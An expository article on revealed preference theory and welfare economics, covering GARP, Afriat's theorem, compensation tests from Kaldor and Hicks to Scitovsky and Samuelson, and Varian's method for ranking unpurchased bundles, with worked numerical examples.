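# Revealed Preference and Welfare: When Observed Choices Show That an Allocation Is Worse for Everyone

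## Choices, preferences and what "worse for everyone" means

Economists use revealed preference theory, which Paul Samuelson began in 1938, to work out what people prefer from what they buy. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, give its main principle, which is that a consumer who picks one collection of goods when another was available shows a preference for the one she picked. Welfare economics is the study of which distributions of goods leave people better or worse off. Both are needed when someone has to judge a distribution from shopping records alone.

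Chambers and Echenique (2025), in *Empirical welfare economics*, call that someone a planner. For each person in a group, the planner has a finite list of past purchases and the prices at the time. On the table are two ways of distributing goods, x and y, and quite possibly nobody in the group ever bought what either would give them. The planner wants to say that y is worse than x for every person. Textbook welfare economics would settle this with each person's utility function, a rule that scores every collection of goods by how much the person likes it. The planner has no utility functions, but the purchases rule many of them out. If every utility function that survives puts x above y for a given person, the planner can rank the two for that person without knowing which function is the true one. (Reading "prefers" as "is better off with" is an assumption, and a disputed one.)

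### Bundles, utilities and efficiency

A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good. With two goods, food and fuel, the bundle (3, 4) is three units of food and four of fuel. A price vector $p$ lists the price of each good, and the cost of a bundle $x$ is $p \cdot x$, the sum of each quantity times its price. At prices (2, 1), the bundle (3, 4) costs 6 + 4 = 10. The planner doesn't see incomes, so she treats what a person spent as that person's budget. Someone who bought $x$ at prices $p$ could have bought any bundle $z$ with $p \cdot z \le p \cdot x$.

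An observation $(p^k, x^k)$ consists of a price vector and the bundle a person bought at those prices. A person's observations form an individual data set, and a group data set contains one individual data set for each person. An allocation is a list of bundles, one for each person.

A utility function $u$ rationalises an individual data set if every recorded purchase was a best affordable choice according to $u$, meaning that $u(z) \le u(x^k)$ whenever $p^k \cdot z \le p^k \cdot x^k$. Only the order of the utility values matters, so doubling them all leaves the preferences unchanged.

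Preferences are monotone if more of every good is better, and convex if a mixture of two bundles is at least as good as the worse of the two. In the notation of *Revealed Convex Preference* (Quah and Tang, 2026), convexity means that if $x$ is at least as good as $z$, then so is $tx + (1-t)z$ for any $t$ between 0 and 1. Someone with convex preferences who is indifferent between (6, 0) and (0, 6) must therefore like (3, 3) at least as much as either. Convexity is often plausible, but a traveller may be equally happy with six nights in Rome or six in Paris and less happy with three in each.

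Given a utility function $u_i$ for each person $i$, an allocation x Pareto dominates y if $u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(y_i)$ for everyone, with a strict inequality for at least one person. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no allocation that uses no more of any good in total Pareto dominates it. Efficiency is a weak requirement, since giving everything to one person is efficient if losing any amount of any good would make that person worse off.

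### What one purchase shows

For example, Ana has two recorded purchases. At prices (2, 1), she bought the bundle (3, 4) and spent 10. At prices (1, 2), she bought the bundle (4, 2) and spent 8.

Ana spent 10 on her first purchase, (3, 4). The bundle (2, 5) would have cost her 9, so (3, 4) is *strictly* revealed preferred to it. The bundle (4, 2) would also have cost 10, so (3, 4) is only *weakly* revealed preferred to it. In general, a purchased bundle $x^k$ is directly weakly revealed preferred to $z$ if $p^k \cdot z \le p^k \cdot x^k$, and directly strictly revealed preferred to $z$ if $p^k \cdot z < p^k \cdot x^k$.

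One unit of unspent money turns "at least as good" into "better" because Ana could have bought more with it. Adding 0.3 of each good to (2, 5) gives (2.3, 5.3), which costs 9.9 and is still within her budget. She chose (3, 4) instead, so (3, 4) is at least as good as (2.3, 5.3). Monotone preferences rank (2.3, 5.3) above (2, 5), so (3, 4) is better than (2, 5). This argument doesn't apply to (4, 2), which costs her whole budget. Ana may have been indifferent between it and (3, 4). Her first purchase alone is consistent with the utility function "twice the food plus the fuel", which gives both bundles a score of 10.

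The argument needs less than monotonicity. In *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem*, De Pascale and Pegon (2026) base it on local non-satiation, the condition that every bundle has a better one arbitrarily close to it. If $z$ is strictly cheaper than the purchased bundle, all bundles close enough to $z$ are also affordable, and at least one of them is better than $z$.

Rankings also chain together. The bundle (5, 1) would have cost 11 when Ana had 10 to spend, so her first purchase by itself is no evidence about it. But at the second prices (5, 1) costs 7 and she spent 8 on (4, 2). So (3, 4) is weakly revealed preferred to (4, 2), which is strictly revealed preferred to (5, 1). Any utility function that fits must satisfy

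$$u(3,4) \ge u(4,2) > u(5,1),$$

and (3, 4) is *indirectly* strictly revealed preferred to (5, 1). A single strict link anywhere makes the whole chain strict; a chain of equal-cost links gives a weak ranking and no more. Chambers and Echenique build monotonicity into the relation as well, so that a bundle with at least as much of every good as a purchased one inherits its rankings. Ana never bought (4, 5), but it contains (3, 4) with something to spare and therefore also ranks above (5, 1).

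Ana's choices leave many pairs of bundles unranked. The bundle (1, 9), for example, would have cost 11 on the first occasion and 19 on the second, more than she could afford either time. Some utility functions that fit her record rank (1, 9) above (3, 4) and others rank it below, and the planner has no grounds for choosing between these functions.

### When a record contradicts itself

Suppose that at prices (1, 2) Ana had bought (2, 5) instead of (4, 2). She would have spent 12 when (3, 4) cost 11, which makes (2, 5) strictly revealed preferred to (3, 4). Her first purchase already showed the reverse. No monotone utility function can satisfy $u(3,4) > u(2,5) > u(3,4)$, so none rationalises the pair of purchases. The purchases are odd because Ana bought more fuel and less food after fuel went from being the cheaper good to the more expensive one.

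The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, forbids this. It requires that no chain of revealed preference return to its start if any link is strict. If Ana's second purchase had been (2, 6), the step from (3, 4) to (2, 6) would be weak, because both bundles cost 10 at the first day's prices. The step back would be strict, because (2, 6) cost 14 and (3, 4) cost only 11 at the second day's prices, so her choices would still violate GARP. GARP does allow a cycle in which every link is between bundles of equal cost. If Ana bought (3, 4) on one day and (4, 3) on another, both times at prices (1, 1), she spent 7 each time and could have had either bundle on either day. Indifference between the bundles explains her choices. The older strong axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker proposed in 1950, rules out even this case, because it forbids every cycle among bundles that are not all the same.

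With two goods, checking purchases in pairs is enough to test consistency. *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) points out that longer cycles start to matter with three goods. In the record below, every pair of purchases is consistent, but the three together are not. Each row gives the cost of all three bundles at the prices of one observation, with the purchased bundle in bold.

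| Prices | Cost of A = (2, 1, 0) | Cost of B = (0, 2, 1) | Cost of C = (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | **5** | 4 | 6 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 6 | **5** | 4 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 4 | 6 | **5** |

The buyer took A when B was cheaper, B when C was cheaper, and C when A was cheaper. In any pair of these bundles, only one is revealed preferred to the other, but the three choices together imply that A is strictly better than itself.

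The chains of inequalities show that anyone who maximises a monotone utility function satisfies GARP. A theorem that Sydney Afriat published in 1967 establishes the surprising converse, that every finite record satisfying GARP can be rationalised by a monotone utility function with convex preferences.

### Why utility needs some structure

All of this had to rely on monotonicity or something like it. Consider a constant utility function, which gives every bundle the same score. Every affordable bundle is then a best affordable bundle, so any purchase is optimal. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) opens its account of Afriat's theorem with the observation that, without further restrictions, utility maximisation has no testable consequences. Monotone preferences can't explain the three-purchase cycle in the table, but the cycle is rational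 for someone who is indifferent between all bundles.

If a constant utility function is allowed, any set of choices passes the test, which also creates a problem for the planner. She wants rankings that hold under *every* utility function that fits a person's choices. A constant function always fits and makes all bundles equally good, so she can never say that y is worse than x for anyone.

Monotonicity and local non-satiation both rule out the constant function. De Pascale and Pegon consider a third remedy, which directly requires strictly cheaper bundles to be strictly worse and places no requirement on bundles of equal cost. This is weaker than GARP because it excludes only cycles in which every link is strict. It would therefore permit Ana's purchases of (3, 4) and (2, 6), but we would have to accept that (3, 4) was not her best affordable choice. Chambers and Echenique require monotone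 utilities, which is the natural choice when people want more of the goods.

### Three claims about an allocation

"The data show that y is worse" can mean at least three things. A profile is a list of utility functions, one for each person, and it fits the data if each function rationalises that person's purchases.

- **(a)** Each person is worse off with y than with x, under every profile that fits.
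- **(b)** The allocation y is Pareto inefficient under every profile that fits.
- **(c)** Those who gain from a change could compensate those who lose and still be better off.

Adding a second person, Ben, is enough to distinguish them. Let x give Ana (3, 4) and Ben (2, 5), and let y give Ana (5, 1) and Ben (4, 2). Ana has the original record, which ranks (3, 4) above (5, 1). Suppose Ben's only recorded purchase was (2, 5) at prices (1, 1). He spent 7 when (4, 2) cost 6, so (2, 5) is strictly better for him than (4, 2). Both people are worse off with y whatever their utilities, so claim (a) holds.

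In that reasoning, the planner never compares Ana's utility with Ben's. The planner checks $u_i(x_i) > u_i(y_i)$ one person at a time, with the same person's function on both sides, so multiplying all of Ana's utilities by a thousand would not change the result. Since each person's purchases restrict only that person's utility, the question about the group splits into separate questions about individuals. Quah and Tang call a person's preference for one bundle over another "identified" if it holds under every convex preference that extends the recorded choices. Claim (a) requires a strict identified preference for every member of the group. This is stronger than Pareto dominance, which allows some people to be indifferent.

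Yet y may be efficient. Suppose each record included one more purchase at prices (1, 2), with Ana buying her share of y, (5, 1), for 7 and Ben buying his, (4, 2), for 8. Neither addition creates a cycle, because the bundles they are known to prefer would have cost more. So some profile fits the extended records and makes these bundles their best choices at those prices. Under that profile, anything Ana or Ben likes better than their share of y costs more than that share, and anything they like equally well costs at least as much. An allocation that Pareto dominated y would therefore cost more than 15 in total. But the 9 units of food and 3 of fuel in y cost exactly 15, so no redistribution of them can Pareto dominate y. The allocation x is better for both people, but it requires different resources, 5 units of food and 9 of fuel, and knowing that x is better is of little use to Ana and Ben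 if those aren't available.

If Ben's only recorded purchase is instead (5, 1) at prices (2, 1), he spent 11 when (4, 2) cost 10, so he strictly prefers Ana's share of y to his own. Ana strictly prefers his share, since she once bought (4, 2) when (5, 1) was cheaper. Swapping the two bundles uses no extra goods and helps both people under every preference profile that fits the data, so y is inefficient and claim (b) holds. But claim (a) now fails for the original x. The utility function "twice the food plus the fuel" fits Ben's single purchase, and it gives his bundle in y a value of 10 and his bundle in x a value of 9. Proving that y is inefficient shows that some allocation improves on it, but not that a particular alternative does.

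Claim (c) gives the least assurance to the people concerned. With Ben's first record, we can consider a move from y to an allocation that has the same totals as x but gives Ana (0.5, 0.5) and Ben (4.5, 8.5). Ana has less of both goods than the (5, 1) she started with, and Ben has more of both than his (4, 2). If Ben gave Ana 2.5 units of food and 3.5 of fuel, they would reach x, which both prefer to y under every profile that fits. The move therefore passes the compensation test, even though Ana is left with almost nothing if Ben keeps the goods.

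Like the other two claims, the test itself uses only each person's own ranking of bundles. It does not require anyone to pay. A planner who recommends the move without payment has judged that Ben's gain outweighs Ana's loss, and nothing either of them buys is evidence for or against that judgment. This is one reason economists argued about compensation tests for decades.

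## National totals and compensation tests, 1938 to 1980

Samuelson's method of 1938 applies to one consumer at a time. Afriat's *The Theory of International Comparisons of Real Income and Prices* (1972) states its central condition for a pair of purchases: if someone bought x when y cost no more, then x must have been too expensive for her when she bought y. Government statisticians don't have such records for every household, but they do have the total quantities a country consumed and the prices. From the late 1930s, economists tried to work out what those totals show about individual consumers.

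The standard work at the time was Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, which judged policy by the real value of national income, meaning the quantities of all goods weighted by their market prices. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, found three weak steps in Pigou's argument for this measure. Pigou had to equate economic welfare with welfare in general, compare one person's satisfaction with another's, and let the value of goods stand in for consumers' surplus, the amount buyers would have paid beyond what they did pay. Lionel Robbins had attacked the second step in 1932, arguing that such comparisons have no scientific basis. Pigou never accepted this. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), he conceded that any two individuals may differ, but thought that representative citizens of Birmingham and of Leeds probably get similar satisfaction from similar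 goods.

### Compensation without payment

Roy Harrod pointed out in 1938 that Robbins's position would stop economists from recommending nearly any policy, because nearly every policy has losers. When Britain repealed the Corn Laws in 1846, for example, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. An economist who isn't allowed to weigh the gain against the loss can't recommend repeal.

Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that no weighing was necessary. In a passage quoted in Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he argued that the economist only has to show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who suffers. Whether the landlords should actually get the money was, he said, "a political question". Hicks took up the idea the same year. He compared the older approach to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different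 principles and averaging the readings with arbitrary weights, which Kaldor's method makes unnecessary. Hicks called a change a "permitted reorganisation" if it would allow compensation and still show a net advantage. He admitted that reformers had usually not compensated anyone, and that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims", but he saw no generally acceptable principle for deciding when to pay.

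Let $X$ be the total of the bundles in allocation x, and $Y$ the total of those in y. A move from y to x passes the Kaldor test if some redistribution of $X$ Pareto dominates y. HET Website's *The Paretian System* attributes a second test to Hicks. The move passes this test if the losers could not bribe the winners to stay at y, meaning that no redistribution of $Y$ Pareto dominates x. Chambers and Echenique call this second condition weak Kaldor dominance and apply it to records of individual purchases.

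Many economists objected that losers gain nothing from compensation that is never paid. In 1950 Ian Little doubted that many people in England would call the community wealthier after a change that made the poor poorer and the rich rich enough to compensate them, if no compensation was paid. Hicks had argued in 1941 that applying the compensation test consistently would benefit everyone in the long run. Little replied that people who lose early have no guarantee of gaining later. Graaff concluded in *Kaldor on Welfare* (1989) that the test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency.

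### What a higher national income proves

Both tests depend on preferences, which statisticians can't observe. In 1940 Hicks proposed a criterion that uses only totals and prices. It ranks x above y if $X$ is worth more than $Y$ at the prices $p$ in x. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, point out that this is the same as requiring the Paasche quantity index, $p \cdot X / p \cdot Y$, to exceed 1.

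The criterion does prove something. Suppose that every person $i$ bought $x_i$ at the same prices $p$, and that $p \cdot X > p \cdot Y$. Now share out $Y$ in any way at all, giving $z_i$ to person $i$, and suppose that everyone likes $z_i$ at least as much as $x_i$. Then no $z_i$ can cost less than $x_i$, because a bundle strictly cheaper than the one a person chose is strictly worse for that person. So $p \cdot z_i \ge p \cdot x_i$ for each person, and adding these up gives

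$$p \cdot Y \;\ge\; \sum_i p \cdot z_i \;\ge\; \sum_i p \cdot x_i \;=\; p \cdot X,$$

which contradicts the assumption that $X$ is worth more. Every possible division of $Y$ therefore leaves at least one person worse off than at x, and the move from y to x passes the Hicks test.

The proof uses only two national totals and a list of prices. It doesn't compare utility between people or require information about who bought what. It does assume that everyone pays the same prices. If prices differ between regions, individual costs no longer add up to the value of a national total.

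The allocation y is one way of dividing $Y$, so the argument also shows that somebody is worse off at y than at x. But it doesn't identify that person or show how the others fare. Suppose that at prices (1, 1) two people each buy (5, 5), for a total of (10, 10), worth 20. The alternative gives one of them (8, 8) and the other (1, 1), for a total of (9, 9), worth 18. National income is 10% lower, and no division of (9, 9) could keep both people as well off as they were with (5, 5). Yet the person with (8, 8) has 60% more of each good than before and prefers the alternative under every monotone utility function.

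Almost everyone can gain even when the totals of both goods fall. Suppose 99 people have (5, 5) each and one person has (505, 505), for a total of (1000, 1000). If the 99 instead have (6, 6) each and the rich person has (400, 400), the total falls to (994, 994), but 99 of the 100 people are better off.

### Scitovsky's reversal

Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that a move from y to x can pass the Kaldor test and that, once society is at x, the move back to y can pass it too.

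For example, suppose Cara's utility is her fuel plus twice her food, and Dev's utility is his food plus twice his fuel. Allocation x divides 10 units of food and 5 of fuel between them, and allocation y divides 5 units of food and 10 of fuel. Cara gets little in x, and Dev gets little in y.

| Allocation | Cara's bundle | Dev's bundle | Cara's utility | Dev's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | (2, 0) | (8, 5) | 4 | 18 |
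| y | (5, 8) | (0, 2) | 18 | 4 |
| The goods in x, redistributed | (10, 2) | (0, 3) | 22 | 6 |
| The goods in y, redistributed | (3, 0) | (2, 10) | 6 | 22 |

The third row is better for both people than y, so moving from y to x passes the Kaldor test. The fourth row is better for both than x, so moving from x to y also passes. Both x and y are efficient divisions of their own totals, so waste doesn't explain the reversal. Feldman explains that such a reversal can arise when one total has more of one good and less of another.

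Scitovsky called the result absurd and proposed a double test, which requires a move to pass the Kaldor test and the reverse move to fail it. The double test leaves x and y unranked. But it ranks the fourth row above x, because the goods in x can't raise Dev's utility above 20 and he has 22 in the fourth row. The fourth row contains the same goods as y, so whether 5 units of food and 10 of fuel count as an improvement on x depends on who holds them.

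William Gorman showed in 1955 that the double test can also fail to be transitive. Suppose a third allocation, w, gives Cara (9, 0) and Dev (0, 4), with utilities of 18 and 8. The double test ranks x above w because x contains more of every good, and no division of the goods in w gives Dev more than 17, while he has 18 at x. The test also ranks w above y because w is as good as y for Cara and better for Dev, and no division of the goods in y gives Cara 18 and Dev more than 4. Transitivity would then require x to rank above y, but the test can't rank the two.

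### Samuelson's frontiers

In *Evaluation of Real National Income* (1950), Samuelson traced the problem to Scitovsky's comparison of two particular points. He thought the test should compare everything that each total makes possible. On a diagram with Cara's utility on the horizontal axis and Dev's on the vertical axis, the utility frontier of a total is a downward-sloping curve. It shows the highest utility Dev can have at each level of Cara's utility when they share that total.

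The frontier for 10 units of food and 5 of fuel runs from (0, 20), where Dev has everything, through (20, 10) to (25, 0). The frontier for 5 of food and 10 of fuel runs from (0, 25) through (10, 20) to (20, 0). They cross where both people have a utility of 13⅓. The fuel-heavy total can give both people more to the left of the crossing, where Dev does better than Cara, and the food-heavy total can do so to the right. Under Samuelson's criterion, one total is better than another only if its frontier lies entirely outside the other's, so neither of these totals is better than the other.

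If one total has more of every good than another, its frontier must lie outside the other's, since everyone can have a share of the extra. In other cases, applying the criterion requires knowing everyone's preferences over a huge range of hypothetical divisions of the totals, which is far more than a statistician knows.

According to Feldman, Samuelson held that a comparison of national incomes can't replace all that information. The inequality $p \cdot X > p \cdot Y$ shows only that x, the point society has actually reached, lies beyond the frontier for $Y$. The two frontiers may cross elsewhere, so the inequality doesn't show that the whole frontier for $X$ lies outside the frontier for $Y$.

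Suppose Cara and Dev consume the food-heavy total in one year at prices (2, 1), with Cara buying (10, 1) and Dev (0, 4). At these prices their total is worth 25 and the fuel-heavy total only 20. In another year they consume the fuel-heavy total at prices (1, 2), with Cara buying (4, 0) and Dev (1, 10). Now the fuel-heavy total is worth 25 and the food-heavy one 20. Each person makes a best affordable choice in both years. So national income, valued at current prices, rises when they move from the first year to the second, and rises again if they move back. Both conclusions are correct in the limited sense of the proof. The fuel-heavy total could never give Cara a bundle worth 21 at first-year prices, as hers was that year, and the food-heavy total could never give Dev one worth 21 at second-year prices, as his was that year.

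A single shopper who bought these two totals at these prices would have violated Samuelson's 1938 condition. Neither Cara nor Dev violates it, since their preferences are the same in both years and only the distribution between them has changed. National aggregates can therefore fail tests such as Varian's of 1982, which treat them as one person's purchases, even when each individual's choices are consistent.

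Economists sometimes go further and assign a utility function to the whole nation, as though a single "representative agent" consumed the total. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Beyond GDP*, calls this approach quite discredited as a measure of social welfare, and cites Alan Kirman's 1992 demonstration that the representative agent can appear better off when every actual person is worse off. The direct comparison of $p \cdot X$ with $p \cdot Y$ rules out this error because it guarantees that at least one person is better off at x.

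Putting the individual gains and losses into money doesn't remove the difficulty. The usual measure is the compensating variation, which is the most a person could give up after a change and still be as well off as before it. It is negative for a loser. Feldman describes a problem that Robin Boadway found in 1974 with adding these amounts up. In an example with a fixed total of (12, 12), allocation A gives Cara (12, 4) and Dev (0, 8), at prices (2, 1). Allocation B gives Cara (8, 0) and Dev (4, 12), at prices (1, 2). Both allocations are efficient, so moving between them can't pass the Kaldor test in either direction. After a move from B to A, Cara spends 28 and could reach her old utility of 16 for 16 units of money, a gain of 12. Dev spends 8 and would need 14 to reach his old utility of 28, a loss of 6. The sum is +6, and by symmetry the sum for the move from A back to B is also +6. This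 inconsistency arises because relative prices change between the two allocations and each person would substitute towards the cheaper good. If relative prices stay the same, the money measures add up without contradiction, and Feldman notes that economic cost-benefit studies usually assume this.

### When totals are enough

Pigou had conjectured that a rise in real national income would reliably indicate an improvement for a fixed group of people, provided that their preferences didn't change and each kept the same share of total income. Moore and Chipman (1980), in *Real National Income with Homothetic Preferences and a Fixed Distribution of Income*, examined the conjecture for homothetic preferences, under which a person whose income doubles at unchanged prices buys twice as much of everything. They considered both potential improvements, in which the gainers could compensate the losers,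 and actual improvements, in which everybody gains. They found that the conjecture holds for either kind of improvement if and only if everyone's preferences are identical.

Identical homothetic preferences are enough when we value both totals at the prices $p$ in x, because people with these preferences buy goods in the same proportions when they face the same prices. Someone with a share $s_i$ of total income therefore consumes $s_i X$ in x and $s_i Y$ in y. If $p \cdot X > p \cdot Y$, then $p \cdot s_i X > p \cdot s_i Y$ for each person, so each person's bundle in x is strictly revealed preferred to their bundle in y. Everyone is therefore better off in x, so no one needs compensation.

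Fixed shares and homothetic preferences aren't enough by themselves. Suppose Cara and Dev have different homothetic preferences and each receives half of total income. The total is (12, 12) in x, at prices (1, 1), and (15, 8) in y, at prices (8, 15). In both cases Cara buys all the food and Dev all the fuel. The total in x is worth more at both sets of prices, by 24 to 23 at the first and 276 to 240 at the second. But Cara's utility falls from 30 in y to 24 in x, so the move from y to x isn't an actual improvement. It isn't a potential one either, because bringing Cara back to 30 would take 6 units of Dev's fuel and leave him with a utility of 12, below his 16 in y. The move passes the Hicks test, as the proof implies, but fails the Kaldor test.

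Fleurbaey describes another approach, which Samuelson suggested in 1956. Suppose a government always redistributes goods to maximise a social welfare function, which scores each allocation by everyone's utilities. Then the best achievable score depends only on the national totals of goods, and revealed preference arguments apply to the nation much as they do to a consumer. Here "improvement" means a higher score, and some people may still lose. Fleurbaey objects that governments can't redistribute at will without affecting production, and that existing distributions aren't optimal.

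Foster and colleagues got further by using each person's expenditure as well as the total. They assumed that everyone has the same strictly concave utility function, valued both allocations at the prices in x, and ranked people from poorest to richest in each allocation. If the combined expenditure of the poorest k people is at least as high in x as in y for every k up to the whole population, and higher for some k, then x has higher social welfare under every welfare function that treats people symmetrically, rises with each person's utility and doesn't favour inequality. For example, giving two people (5, 5) each passes this test against giving one (8, 8) and the other (1, 1), because the poorest person has 10 instead of 2 and the total is 20 instead of 18, although the person who would have had (8, 8) still prefers y.

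To rule out such a person, the comparison has to hold for each individual separately. If $p \cdot x_i > p \cdot y_i$ for every $i$, and each person chose $x_i$ at prices $p$, then everyone is better off with $x$. This test allows people to have different preferences and assumes nothing about shares of income, but it requires knowing what each person bought and what each would get instead. Afriat had already written in 1972 that comparisons of real national income seemed to have little room for development, except for those "that refer directly to individuals".

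## Varian's inequalities for ranking unobserved bundles, 1967 to 1982

If a person bought x, comparing the costs of x and y can show that y is worse for her. But planners often have to judge allocations that don't exist yet. Suppose person A bought (6, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 6) at prices (2, 1), and a reform would move her from x = (3.5, 3.5) to y = (4, 0), neither of which she has ever bought. The table gives the cost of all four bundles at each set of prices, with her purchases in bold.

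| Prices | (6, 1) | (1, 6) | x = (3.5, 3.5) | y = (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | **8** | 13 | 10.5 | 4 |
| (2, 1) | 13 | **8** | 10.5 | 8 |

Both of A's purchases are revealed preferred to y, but no chain of purchases can rank x above y. Such a chain would have to start from a purchase with no more of either good than x has, and x has less food than (6, 1) and less fuel than (1, 6). With the method in Hal Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982), her two purchases do prove that she is worse off with y than with x, provided her preferences are convex. The method relies on Afriat's theorem, which replaces the search for a utility function with a list of linear inequalities.

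### Afriat's theorem

Afriat circulated *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* as a discussion paper in 1964, and the *International Economic Review* published it in February 1967. In its modern form, Afriat's theorem is that the following four statements about a finite record of purchases $(p^k, x^k)$ are equivalent.

1. Some locally non-satiated utility function rationalises the record.
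2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers $U^k$ and $\lambda^k > 0$, one pair for each purchase, such that for all purchases $k$ and $l$
$$U^l \le U^k + \lambda^k\, p^k \cdot (x^l - x^k).$$
4. Some continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalises the record.

A utility function is concave if the utility of any weighted average of two bundles is at least the same weighted average of their utilities. For instance, half of one bundle plus half of another must have at least the average of the two bundles' utilities. Anyone with a concave utility function has convex preferences.

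Demuynck and Hjertstrand explain where the inequalities come from. We can read $U^k$ as the utility of the purchase $x^k$, and $\lambda^k$ as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility that one more unit of money would have brought at the time. A smooth concave function never rises above its tangents, so the utility of $x^l$ is at most $U^k$ plus the slope of the function at $x^k$ times the move from $x^k$ to $x^l$. If a shopper buys the best bundle she can afford, and it includes some of every good, her marginal utility for each good equals $\lambda^k$ times its price. Substituting $\lambda^k p^k$ for the slope gives the inequality.

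Ana, for example, bought (3, 4) at prices (2, 1) and (4, 2) at prices (1, 2). Both bundles cost 10 at the first prices, and (3, 4) cost 3 more than (4, 2) at the second. Her inequalities are therefore $U^2 \le U^1$ and $U^1 \le U^2 + 3\lambda^2$. The numbers $U^1 = 10$, $U^2 = 8$ and $\lambda^1 = \lambda^2 = 1$ satisfy both.

Any solution gives us a utility function:

$$u(z) = \min_k \left\{ U^k + \lambda^k\, p^k \cdot (z - x^k) \right\}.$$

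For Ana, this is the smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$, where $z_1$ is food and $z_2$ is fuel. The inequalities make $u(x^k)$ equal to $U^k$. If Ana could afford $z$ when she bought $x^k$, then $p^k \cdot (z - x^k)$ is zero or negative, so $u(z)$ is at most $U^k$. The function therefore fits her choices, because no bundle she could afford has higher utility than the one she bought. It is concave because it is the minimum of linear functions.

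Showing that GARP guarantees a solution is harder. Dziewulski and colleagues do this by working down from the top of the revealed preference ranking. Purchases that no other purchase outranks get $U = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$. At each level below, they set $U$ low enough to satisfy the inequalities that involve the purchases above, then $\lambda$ high enough to satisfy the same inequalities in the other direction. A high enough $\lambda$ always exists because any higher-ranked purchase must have been unaffordable when the shopper bought the lower one. Otherwise the lower one would be revealed preferred to it. The proof uses GARP only for purchases on the same level. These have equal $U$, so the inequalities require that none of them was strictly cheaper than another when the shopper bought the other one, and GARP guarantees this.

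The recipe assigns both of Ana's purchases a score of 0 instead of 10 and 8. Both sets of scores fit her choices, because she may have been indifferent between the two bundles.

This freedom creates a trap for anyone who wants to use the theorem for welfare comparisons. The smaller of $2z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 + 2z_2$ is 11 for the bundle (1, 9) and 10 for (3, 4). It would be tempting to conclude that Ana prefers (1, 9), but her purchases don't rank these bundles. Pretend that she also bought (1, 9), at prices (3, 1), and give this imaginary purchase $U = 9$ and $\lambda = 1$. All the inequalities still hold, and the utility function becomes the smallest of

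$$2z_1 + z_2, \qquad z_1 + 2z_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 3z_1 + z_2 - 3.$$

This function explains her real purchases as well as the previous one, but now (1, 9) scores 9, while (3, 4) still scores 10. Finding one utility function that fits therefore isn't enough to rank the bundles, so Varian's method considers all the imaginary purchases that the record allows.

### Why concavity costs nothing

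Statements 1 and 4 of the theorem are equivalent, although only statement 4 includes concavity. An economist who tests purchases for consistency can therefore assume concave utility without rejecting any record she would otherwise have accepted.

The traveller dislikes splitting six nights between Rome and Paris. If a night costs 1 in either city and he has 6 to spend, he buys (6, 0) or (0, 6) and never (3, 3). The concave utility function "total number of nights" explains these purchases, but it wrongly ranks (3, 3) as equal to them. His purchases at fixed prices per night will never reveal this error, because he always prefers one of the extremes. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, quote Samuelson's 1950 remark that points like (3, 3) are "shrouded in eternal darkness".

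The traveller example shows why assuming *convex preferences* adds no restriction on the observed choices. Assuming a concave utility function is stronger, because it also restricts the sizes of the gaps between utilities. Polisson and Renou show that we can always choose gaps that allow a concave function. They consider a shopper who buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and who prefers the bundles in that order. Suppose we give them utilities of 3, 1 and 0. The bundle (3, 1) is halfway between (4, 1) and (2, 1), so a concave function would have to give it at least 1.5. But (3, 1) cost 8 when the shopper spent 8 on (2, 2), so its utility can't exceed that of (2, 2), which is 1.

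Utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 keep the same order and, with $\lambda$ equal to 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, satisfy every Afriat inequality. The general method is to make the gaps between utilities shrink towards the top of the ranking. Because the record is finite, some rate of shrinkage is fast enough to satisfy the inequalities for all the purchases at once.

All of this depends on linear budgets, where each unit of a good costs the same as the last. Quah and Tang point out that under non-linear pricing, convexity becomes a restriction that purchases can violate. For example, a shopper might buy (5.5, 0) one day and (0, 5.5) another, both at prices (1, 1). Both bundles are strictly revealed preferred to (1, 4), which would have cost 5. On a third day, large quantities of either good carry a surcharge, and she can afford any bundle satisfying both $z_1 + 2z_2 \le 9$ and $2z_1 + z_2 \le 9$. She buys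 (1, 4), although she could have had (3, 3).

Nobody with convex monotone preferences would do this. Someone with these preferences would like (2.75, 2.75) at least as much as the worse of (5.5, 0) and (0, 5.5), and therefore more than (1, 4), and she would like (3, 3) even more. Yet the three purchases form no cycle, and monotone preferences that aren't convex can explain them.

The assumption of convex preferences also matters more when ranking bundles that nobody bought. Varian's rankings hold for every concave monotone utility function that fits the purchase data, but someone with non-convex preferences could make the same purchases as person A and still prefer y to x.

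### Imagining the purchase of x

Varian first asks at what prices person A could have bought x without contradicting her record. A price vector $q$ is a supporting price of x if the record still satisfies GARP after we add the imaginary purchase $(q, x)$.

Varian's Fact 2 describes all such prices with linear inequalities. If a purchase $x^k$ is weakly revealed preferred to x, then x must not be strictly revealed preferred to $x^k$. So $x^k$ has to cost at least as much as x at prices $q$. If $x^k$ is strictly revealed preferred to x, then x must not be revealed preferred to $x^k$ even weakly, and $x^k$ has to cost more than x:

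$$q \cdot x \le q \cdot x^k \quad \text{if } x^k \text{ is weakly revealed preferred to } x,$$
$$q \cdot x < q \cdot x^k \quad \text{if } x^k \text{ is strictly revealed preferred to } x.$$

As usual, the revealed preference may run through a chain of other purchases.

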